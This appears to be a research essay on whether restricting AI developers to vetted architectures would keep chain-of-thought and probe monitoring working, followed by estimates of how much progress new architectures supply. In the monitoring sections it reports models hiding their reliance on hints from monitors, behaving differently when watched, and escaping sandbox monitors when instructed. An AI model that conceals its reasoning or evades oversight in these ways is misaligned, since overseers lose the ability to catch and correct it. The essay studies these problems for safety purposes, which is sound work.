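Looped transformers have no such gap, because each extra pass adds only 5,340 to the depth. A ceiling of 17,000 would allow three passes, 34,000 would allow six and 100,000 would allow eighteen. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these ceilings. The lowest has the advantage that models of that depth already exist, but it only reflects what developers happen to have built, including oddities such as DeepSeek's routine.

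Fabien Roger proposed a threshold of 100,000 serial operations in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. A human brain would take 100 seconds to perform that many if each neuron took a millisecond to fire. Roger counted about 400 operations in one pass through GPT-3, whereas Redwood's formula gives about 8,000. His threshold would be about two million by Redwood's count, so a law that copied his number but used Redwood's formula would be wrong by a factor of 20.

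A fixed ceiling on depth would also have to be raised periodically. Redwood Research estimates that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, ordinary transformers will get about 22% deeper each year, doubling in depth every three to four years. A ceiling at twice today's depth would begin to block them around 2030. A developer could reach that ceiling immediately by running an existing design's layers twice.

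Capability does not follow depth closely. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the length of problem models can solve without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The depth of open models has hardly grown in recent years. So models could keep getting better at unwritten reasoning even if a rule capped their depth. A limit on that ability would be closer to what matters, but developers can measure it only after training, and researchers have no standard way to make a model try its hardest.

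A rule would also have to say which number of passes counts for a looped model. Redwood thinks the greatest depth used in practice matters most, but would also like to know the greatest depth at which a model works well. If a rule covered only the passes in use, a developer could train a model to work with 64, run it with two, and raise the number later. If it covered every number that works well, the developer would have to test the finished model, which gives up the main advantage of a rule based on depth. A reviewer could instead check the training code for the largest number of passes used in training, but the model might still work with more.

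## Which design changes break which safety tools?

A ceiling on depth applies equally to latent reasoning models and some text diffusion models, because both do a lot of computing between readable outputs. But depth measures only how much a model could leave out of its text, and a monitor might still catch what matters. Since June 2026, several groups have tried safety tools on small models with unusual designs, and the results do not correlate closely with depth.

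A design change breaks a safety tool by removing something the tool depends on, such as the model's need to write down its reasoning or the stable activations that a probe reads. Feature dictionaries, which list the labelled components researchers have found in a model's activations, also depend on stable activations.

In the table, "tested" means that an experiment, usually on small models, supports the entry. "Inferred" means that the entry is a prediction based on how the design works.

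| Design change | Reading the chain of thought | Probes and feature dictionaries | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | Tested: no text to read; translating the internal states worked for maths but not for general questions | Tested: probes caught reliance on a hint, but did worse on unfamiliar general questions | Inferred: tests still run, but testers lose a main sign that the model recognised them |
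| Looped transformer | Tested: weaker on three of eight tasks when the model had instructions to conceal a hint | Inferred: probes may need refitting for each pass | Inferred: little change |
| Text diffusion | Tested: about as good as on an ordinary model, over long answers | Partly tested: people can mostly read what passes between drafts; one standard tool struggled on the middle layers | Inferred: little change |
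| State-space and hybrid models | Inferred: little change while the model still has to write | Tested: simple methods carried over; many others do not directly apply | Inferred: little change |
| Test-time learning | Inferred: reasoning can move into the weights | Inferred: tools go out of date as the weights change | Inferred: results go out of date too |
| Rewards that depend on the chain of thought | Tested: the text can become misleading | Inferred: still work, unless the reward uses them as well | Inferred: testers lose the same sign as with latent reasoning |
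| Heavier reinforcement learning | Tested: conflicting results | Inferred: need refitting | Inferred: models may get better at recognising tests |

### Latent reasoning

Latent reasoning removes the written reasoning, so monitoring depends on how much of it other tools can recover. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this on four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. One version answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in a small number of internal states. Both latent versions were trained to imitate a model that wrote its steps. One of them, SIM-CoT, also came with a decoder trained to turn each internal state back into the written step it replaced.

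The monitors had to detect when a model relied on a hint. Ferreira and colleagues added a user's guess at the answer to each question, and the guess was always correct. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the guess and a different answer without it. The original models followed hints at very different rates, so the researchers trained them further until they gave the hinted answer more than 90% of the time. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. Flagging every matching answer would not have worked, because the model would sometimes have given the same answer without the hint. The researchers scored each monitor by how often it ranked a case of reliance above a case without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

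The best monitor in most cases was a probe on the model's activations as it gave its answer. On a second collection of maths problems, not used in its training, the probe scored 0.91 for the model with written reasoning and 0.87 and 0.85 for the latent ones. Monitors that read the written maths did almost as well, mainly because when a model follows a hint, its working often leads to one number and its answer gives another. This happened in 79% of the hint-driven answers and 4% of the rest. The researchers also translated the latent states with the logit lens, which shows the tokens an internal state would produce if turned straight into output. For maths, a monitor trained on these translations caught up with one trained on written reasoning.

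The safety tools worked less well on general-knowledge questions. Many chains of reasoning can support the same answer, so hint-driven answers contradicted the written reasoning only 26% of the time. The translated states were mostly unreadable fragments, and SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same empty phrase for every state. On an unfamiliar set of questions, the probe's score fell from about 0.91 to 0.74 for one latent model and from about 0.78 to 0.53, close to guessing, for SIM-CoT. It fell less for the model with written reasoning, from about 0.81 to 0.76.

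Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model wrote out its reasoning. That fits their results, but a hint's influence is easy for a probe to detect, and this probe was trained on labelled examples of the behaviour it had to catch. It also worked on the version that did no reasoning, so it detects that a hint mattered without revealing what the model worked out. The general-knowledge test is weak for a different reason, because the version without reasoning was the most accurate (68%, against 63% to 66% for the others). The latent states may not have contributed much on that test.

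Recognising a known behaviour is much easier than working out what a model is thinking. The small experiment described earlier attempted the harder task, in which a second model tried to answer open questions about latent steps, and that model kept giving the final answer. This task is also closer to what investigators did with the chain of thought after the Hugging Face attack, when they didn't know in advance what they were looking for. Ferreira and colleagues do cite one encouraging case, where a probe on the latent states of a deliberately corrupted model detected misaligned reasoning although the output looked fine. They leave open whether such signals would survive reinforcement learning.

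### Looped transformers

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, compared different numbers of passes in one model, a comparison missing from Astra's system card. They ran Ouro, ByteDance's small looped model, on eight kinds of question with its usual four passes, then with six and eight. They planted information in each question, usually the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and a second model judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on it.

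Their score divides the share of correct answers that the monitor traces to the hint by the smallest share that the hint must have caused. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right without a hint and 80% with one. The hint must have caused at least half of the correct answers the model gave with it, so a monitor that traces 30% of those answers to the hint scores 60%. Unlike OpenAI's measure, this score does not account for false alarms.

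When the researchers instructed the smaller Ouro model to conceal the hint, the score on logic puzzles fell from 77.9% with four passes to 41.8% with eight. It also fell from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering, while the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Accuracy mostly held up and the chains of thought did not consistently get shorter, so Raschka's explanation for Astra, that a more capable model writes less, does not cover this case. In the examples Wang and colleagues read, the model with four passes often worked back openly from the user's guess, but with more passes it tended to treat the guess as a check on its own work or leave it out.

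Eight passes is only twice Ouro's normal depth, so a limit of twice a vetted design's depth would have allowed a change that cut the monitor's score on one task almost in half.

Looping by itself may do less harm. Wang and colleagues also compared the two-pass Nanbeige with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under instructions to conceal the hint, Nanbeige averaged 78.8% and the others between 66.2% and 79.3%. But these models differ in data and training as well as layout, and those differences could easily hide a moderate effect of looping. The Ouro comparison is cleaner, but it covers one family of small models, run with more passes than its developers use by default.

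Loops also complicate probes because the same layer does early processing on one pass and later processing on the next. A probe fitted to the layer's activations on the first pass may therefore be inaccurate on the second.

### Text diffusion

DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts 256 tokens at once and then revises the whole draft, usually 12 to 16 times and at most 48. It carries the tokens from each draft to the next, along with a list of numbers for each position that blends the most likely tokens. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model it resembles, if people can't read those blends, and 1.1 times if they can.

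To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues cut each blend down to the tokens with a probability above 3%. DiffusionGemma scored about the same on tests of programming, competition mathematics and science, so it did not need the other tokens. The researchers then examined the remaining tokens on 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest drafts, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text, so the blends mostly hold guesses at that text.

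Engels and colleagues also ran OpenAI's monitorability tests on both models and got similar scores, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought. However, most answers spanned many drafts, and each finished draft is fixed text that the next one builds on, much as an ordinary model builds on its earlier tokens. The team did not test monitorability within a single draft, and later models may write much longer passages at once.

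A reasoning step can disappear as a model revises its draft. The researchers asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on the ones before it, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, DiffusionGemma first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The finished answer did not reveal this step. This example is harmless, but a monitor can catch such steps only by reading the intermediate drafts, which makes monitoring slower and more expensive.

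The team struggled, however, to get the logit lens to work on the model's middle layers. Engels and colleagues also warn that their findings may depend on how DiffusionGemma was trained. Its design pushes the blends towards ordinary tokens, and a lot of reinforcement learning on final results could make them more opaque. A reviewer who used this study to approve text diffusion in general would be approving untested models.

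### State-space models and models that keep learning

State-space models such as Mamba don't use attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier tokens. They still write out their reasoning, so the change mainly threatens tools that inspect activations. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), researchers reproduced three transformer findings on Mamba and a similar model called RWKV. They steered a model by adding a list of numbers to its activations, read its likely next token from its middle layers, and used simple probes to recover the correct answer from a model that had learned to give a wrong one.

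These methods need only the numbers that pass from layer to layer, which recurrent models also have. Tracing a circuit, the chain of parts that produces a particular behaviour, is harder because many methods for doing so follow attention from token to token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, concludes that many techniques do not directly apply to recurrent models. It still lists basic open questions about them, such as how their state stores information and how to trace a cause through successive updates. But Engels and colleagues mention a study in which researchers used a transformer technique to find a known circuit in Mamba. Researchers still have to do this work for each new mechanism. Hybrid models, which mix attention layers with recurrent ones, should need it for any circuit that runs through both.

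Test-time learning can make both probes and behavioural test results go out of date, and how quickly this happens matters most. A developer could measure the speed by fitting a probe, letting the model update itself on a fixed amount of new text, and checking the probe at intervals. If the probe stayed accurate for months, the developer could refit it on a schedule, but if it failed within a single task, it would be no use for that design.

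### Changes in training

Rewards that depend on the chain of thought can make it misleading, but forbidding them would rule out potentially useful training. Korbak and colleagues point out that supervising the reasoning directly could make models reason in safer ways and help developers train them on tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

Developers can also break such a rule by accident. Engels and colleagues cite an April 2026 article in which Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research say that Anthropic had repeatedly trained against the chain of thought unintentionally. A company's stated policy is therefore weak evidence of what its training code does.

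The evidence on heavier reinforcement learning has changed within about a year. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues worried that more of it would pull the chain of thought away from ordinary human language. Later that year *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability, even at the largest scale of the time. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, but that longer reasoning and more post-training both reduced that control.

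Then in November OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can each increase control. This agrees with what OpenAI had seen in Astra. The earlier results may still hold for the models OpenAI studied at the time. But a training method that passed its tests in 2025 might not pass them now, so reviewers would have to repeat the tests as developers scaled the method up.

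### Decline without a new architecture

The same OpenAI study suggests that freezing designs may not preserve monitoring. Models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps as the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model falls. Some architectural changes also help, but a developer can lower perplexity using more data and computing power, without a new design. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

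OpenAI measured how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control its written reasoning on request. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, and neither directly tests whether a monitor would catch sabotage. Still, the results are consistent with the yearly doubling, described earlier, in the length of problem that models can solve without writing anything down.

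Models can also use meaningless text to do extra computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes tests with filler tokens, which are fixed sequences unrelated to the question. Each filler token gives the model another run through its layers before it has to answer, and frontier models used the extra computation without special training. According to the paper, developers have practical reasons to encourage this kind of reasoning. A monitor reading the text would find "no interpretable trace" of the computation behind it.

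The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has followed these trends from outside the companies. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), published in May, describes how the foundations of oversight are likely to erode. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the report drew on 25 expert interviews and covered audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. The experts disagreed on some points, including latent reasoning.

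By December the institute had results from testing new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网, the institute now estimates that Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a strong student up to about 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning. The limit for the earlier models it tested was at most about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out in this way in ordinary use.

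Monitors that see only a model's actions have weakened too. In simulated environments that restrict what a model can do, recent models instructed to break out got past these monitors more often than older models did. The monitors still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. That fits the older argument for reading the chain of thought, which is that difficult misbehaviour takes more steps and so leaves more to notice. Behavioural testing also has a problem, because models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored.

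AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that one recent incident happened during the institute's own testing, so this is a practical concern for testers as well as companies. The institute's trends can't distinguish the effects of architecture from those of training, because developers rarely disclose either in detail. OpenAI's study does this better because it considered pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data as separate causes.

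### What a restriction would protect

A design restriction would protect monitoring best against large-scale latent reasoning, test-time learning and, if it covered training methods, rewards that depend on the chain of thought. In a post The Stack quoted after Astra's release, Korbak wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

The restriction would do little against a vetted design that keeps getting better at predicting text, and it could hold back a text diffusion model that did about as well as an ordinary one. Its value therefore depends on how the harm new designs do to safety tools compares with the decline in those tools that would happen anyway.

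Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage on today's vetted design, and this rate falls by ten points with each new generation. If the rate is two points lower on a looped version of the same model, restricting that version avoids only about a fifth of the loss expected from one generation. If the rate is 30 points lower on a latent-reasoning version, the restriction avoids a loss equal to three generations' decline. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for a frontier model.

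To get them, a developer would have to run the paired comparison described earlier at three or more sizes and refit each safety tool to each model. The planted misbehaviour should include kinds the tools' builders have never seen, because the probes that did well in Ferreira's experiment had been trained on examples of the behaviour they were detecting. If the gap between the two designs stayed small as the models grew, restricting the new design would add little protection. If the gap widened, there would be a strong case for holding the new design back, and results from small models would be a poor guide to large ones.

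Simpler measures could give an early warning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. The paper applies these measures to hard problems that the model has solved. They do not detect text written to mislead, so a good score would be necessary but not enough.

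*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches harm, and proposes an indicator for each. When several indicators worsen at once, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. That would help reviewers decide whether the design, the training or just a weak monitor caused the failure.

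Outsiders can run only a small part of this programme. Wang and colleagues found just one open family of looped models, Ouro, that reasons well and lets researchers vary the number of passes. Ouro models are tiny, so evidence about frontier models will have to come from the companies that train them or from outsiders they give access to.

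## How much AI progress comes from new architectures?

Restricting developers to vetted architectures would slow AI a great deal if most recent gains came from new architectures, and it would give developers a strong reason to break the rule. They would lose little if most gains came from computing power, better data and better training. Companies can work this out for their own models, but they don't publish the answer, so outsiders have to estimate it from public models, small experiments and a few recent disclosures.

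### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much training compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers and guesses that companies do something similar. In the example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Based on how its 2025 methods perform at various sizes, it calculates that they would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. The new methods used about a third of that, so the company reports a threefold gain.

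The threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite in their draft treaty comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Ho's team compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 22,000-fold over the period. The paper covers only pretraining, and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

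A newer estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then fitted this equation:

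capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is how good the algorithms are. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly gain in capability from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

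This figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. When the team estimated k from every model with known compute, the rate fell to between 2.7 and 3.5. That method is probably biased downwards, because larger models also tend to be newer, so some of the gains from their better algorithms are counted as gains from compute.

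*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 37. It uses a different measure, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, estimates 16 to 60, but it measures how quickly followers cut the compute needed to match what a leading model has already done. Followers can train on data that the leader's model generates, so they should improve faster than the leader.

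### Why architecture is hard to pick out

None of these estimates separates architecture from everything else that changed, and how much a new architecture helps depends on the size of the training run. Davidson's example is a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many parallel parts. To use invented numbers again, this design might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A company that adopted it early and then trained ever larger models would seem to make algorithmic progress every year without inventing anything more.

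Davidson's remedy is to train models with the new methods at the old scale. In his example, the 2026 methods with 10^25 operations match the 2025 methods with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain is a factor of 2.5, not 3. He thinks the distortion is small for companies, which probably compare models only months apart. It is much larger in estimates that span a decade.

Gains from different changes also overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a small modern transformer, swapped out one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to a factor of 21.7, but the modern transformer was actually 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before 2017.

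Developers have spent years finding good settings for transformers and much less time on other designs, so a rival architecture can look worse than it is. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and warn that better settings might narrow the gap they measured between LSTMs and transformers.

Better data can also look like a better architecture. A LessWrong post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), discusses nanochat, a small open model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The author guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, a better learning algorithm for 5, and fitting the software to the hardware for 2.5. The author chose these factors to multiply to 600, and other splits would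 fit equally well.

### What the transformer contributed

Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate the causes. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million weights, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated this trend to the much larger runs of 2023 and added estimates for other changes.

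| Change | Type | Gain by 2023 | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | Architecture | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | Training method | 3.7× | 16% |
| Smaller changes, including mixture of experts | Mostly architecture | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. Their product is about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained compared with the 22,000 in Ho's 2024 paper. Better data, many small innovations or an error in the extrapolation could explain the difference, since a small change in the measured trend has a large effect at the scale of 2023.

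The 16% came from correcting a mistake in a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, which had advised developers to use most extra compute for bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers should instead increase model size and training data in equal proportion.

Developers already have the transformer, and a rule that counted it as vetted would let them keep its whole advantage, including the part that grows as they train larger models. Architecture's share of more than 70% in the table is therefore not its share of the progress a restriction would prevent. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four changes made after 2017. The modern one was better by about the same factor at every size they tried, so the gain from those changes showed no sign of growing with scale.

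The LessWrong post roughly estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. That includes a factor of two or three from mixture of experts, less than 1.5 from five common refinements that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and perhaps two from tricks they left out. The author says they have no experience training language models and takes most of the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues. The total leaves out changes to attention that let models read much longer texts. These changes are partly architectural and probably very important, but the author could not find a way to measure them.

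### Anthropic's compute and OpenAI's view of scaling

The companies' statements suggest that algorithms as a whole matter a great deal. In his December reply to Pachocki, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes post-training. One reply points out that because the claim covers only most of the models, the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

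A design restriction that applied only above 10^26 training operations would not have covered most of this year's Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report in Chinese, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone would miss some capable models, and that the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

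Pachocki gives scale a larger role, since he thinks most techniques only make use of what a model gains from pretraining. He has also said that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power. If he is right, researchers discover new algorithms as they scale up and could not expect the same progress without more compute.

Both men can be right, because Kaplan's figure is for the compute that goes into one model, and companies also use compute for experiments. Based on an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training takes about a tenth of all research compute. On that assumption, a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations might use another 9 × 10^26 on experiments.

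Whitfill and colleagues turn the idea that algorithms depend on experiments into a model, borrowed from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth rate of compute for experiments

Here λ is how much extra compute speeds up research, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the two are equal, a company whose experimental compute grows fourfold a year will also improve its algorithms fourfold a year. If compute growth drops to twofold, so does algorithmic progress. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, which show growth slowing around 2028, moves the model's projected date for AI that succeeds on half of one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033.

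The model assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. When the team added human researchers, halving compute growth cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version assumed OpenAI's staff would grow 1.6-fold a year, and AI agents now add research labour much faster than that. McCandlish expects AI's work on algorithms to speed up progress even if training runs grow little. The 2033 date is therefore probably too late, but compute for experiments can still limit how quickly agents test ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

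None of this shows how much progress comes from new architectures, because algorithmic progress in this sense also includes better data, reinforcement learning and training tricks. Anthropic could therefore have made large gains with a nearly unchanged architecture.

### The cost of forgoing new architectures

Suppose algorithms improve sixfold a year and new architectures account for a share f of that gain, measured in logarithms. A developer restricted to old architectures would improve its algorithms by a factor of only 6^(1−f) a year, and would need 6^f times as much compute to make up each year's difference. If f is 0.3, its algorithms would improve about 3.5-fold a year, and it would need about 1.7 times as much compute.

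These figures can also be turned into time. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress supplies 60% to 80% of all AI progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and more spending on data. At 70%, the losses are:

| Architectural share f | Extra compute needed per year | Progress lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2× | 0.8 months |
| 0.15 | 1.3× | 1.3 months |
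| 0.3 | 1.7× | 2.5 months |
| 0.5 | 2.4× | 4.2 months |

The public evidence suggests an f of 0.1 to 0.15. If all of the 2.6-fold gain from smaller changes in Gundlach's study was architectural and came in the six years after 2017, it amounts to at most 17% a year, or an f of 0.09. The LessWrong author's 30% a year gives 0.15, and the guess of fivefold over seven years for nanochat gives 0.13. These figures are not independent, because the author relied on Gundlach's results. They are also a little too high because they include some changes to training, and too low because they leave out the long-context improvements.

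The yearly loss is better established than f, the share of progress that comes from architecture. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, a 30% architectural gain makes f about 0.24, but the developer still forgoes the same 30% gain. Uncertainty about the overall rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters less than it seems, provided researchers measure the architectural gain directly.

An average may still understate the loss, because a restriction would hold back particular designs, some of which developers chose for their efficiency. SMELT estimates that looped transformers save 6.8% to 18% of training compute, a one-off gain of 1.07 to 1.22 times, which is consistent with a low f. The full-bandwidth transformer, which passes its internal state along with each written token, matched ordinary models trained on twice as much text. If that held at full scale, losing this one design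 would set progress back about as much as a year of restriction at an f of 0.4. If Kahn's figure of up to 90% for looping were right, the loss would be up to tenfold, more than a year of all algorithmic progress. An f of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable cautious assumption for an ordinary year, though the historical evidence favours a lower value.

Recent data could raise or lower the estimate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on held-out material from its own codebase, and found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If new architectures caused much of the acceleration, estimates based on models up to 2023 are too low. Better data could equally be the cause, as the title of an article cited by Gundlach and colleagues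 suggests: *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. OpenAI could find out by training one of its 2026 architectures on 2025 data with 2025 methods.

All these values of f cover only architecture. A rule that also froze training methods would slow progress more, because recent gains seem tied to those methods. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, dates the acceleration to April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

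### What another transformer would change

The low estimates of f come from years in which no public architecture replaced the transformer. But if a rule adopted in 2016 had vetted only LSTMs, developers who followed it would, by Gundlach's extrapolation, have needed 77 times as much compute as their rivals at the scale of 2017 and 352 times as much by 2023. No plausible increase in spending would have closed that gap.

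If a breakthrough worth a factor of 77 came once every ten years, it would add an average of about 54% a year. Together with ordinary architectural gains of 30%, this would double training efficiency each year, equivalent to an f of about 0.4. If AI researchers found such designs every three years, the breakthroughs alone would be worth more than fourfold a year. With only one example, nobody can say how often to expect them. The effect of a restriction would also be uneven, slowing progress little for years and then suddenly a great deal once a much better design appeared.

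Developers would probably notice a design as good as the transformer even if the rule limited it to small models. The modern transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of about 10^15 operations, a ten-millionth of the lower threshold in the draft treaty. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that some innovations look modest at small scale, and that others might make small models worse. Under a restriction, nobody would train those designs at the scale where they begin to outperform existing ones, so developers and regulators would not know what they were giving up.

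## How far can models improve inside vetted designs?

If new architectures supply only about a tenth of algorithmic progress, developers who kept today's architectures would still make most of the gains. AI agents could choose better training data, build new reinforcement learning environments and train models to reason for longer. They could also give finished models better tools or have many copies work together, neither of which a limit on model design would restrict.

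### Equal pretraining, unequal models

Kaplan's December reply to Pachocki has the best evidence of how much a model can gain after pretraining. He set each model's pretraining loss beside its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in Chinese, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
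|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out 14 months later, is 20 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. OpenAI had made GPT-4.5 a bigger model, whereas it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to write long chains of thought. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that a model's loss puts a lower limit on what it can do, but not an upper limit.

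Two models with equal loss may have different architectures, and OpenAI has not published the architecture of any of these models. Open models allow a cleaner comparison. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking four months later. They have the same architecture, and Epoch AI scores them at 140.4 and 145.1. DeepSeek's R1 gained 2.4 points from further training between January and May 2025, though that is within the margin of error.

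Over a longer period the gains are larger. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, scored 152. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase, reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing little change in pretraining between the two models. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, apart from GPT-4.5. He could be wrong, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may hide some improvement in pretraining.

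### What each route adds

Better training data can make up for a large difference in model size. Microsoft's phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion weights and an architecture much like that of Meta's Llama 2, but it was trained on heavily filtered web pages and text written by other models. Epoch AI scores it at 117, against 94 for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 114 for the 70-billion-weight version. Scores for models this weak are very uncertain, and the model-written text may resemble benchmark questions, which would inflate phi-3-mini's score. AI agents already do similar work on PostTrainBench, where the architecture is fixed.

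New reinforcement learning environments can teach a model new skills without any change to its architecture or learning algorithm. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for faster progress on four measures of capability and found it on three. Separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models fit the data best, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. On the main index, the best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024.

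The fourth measure, which did not speed up, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not used reinforcement learning to train models for these conditions, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so gains may be smaller in work that is hard to check. Epoch AI also cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, because companies adopted both within a few months of each other.

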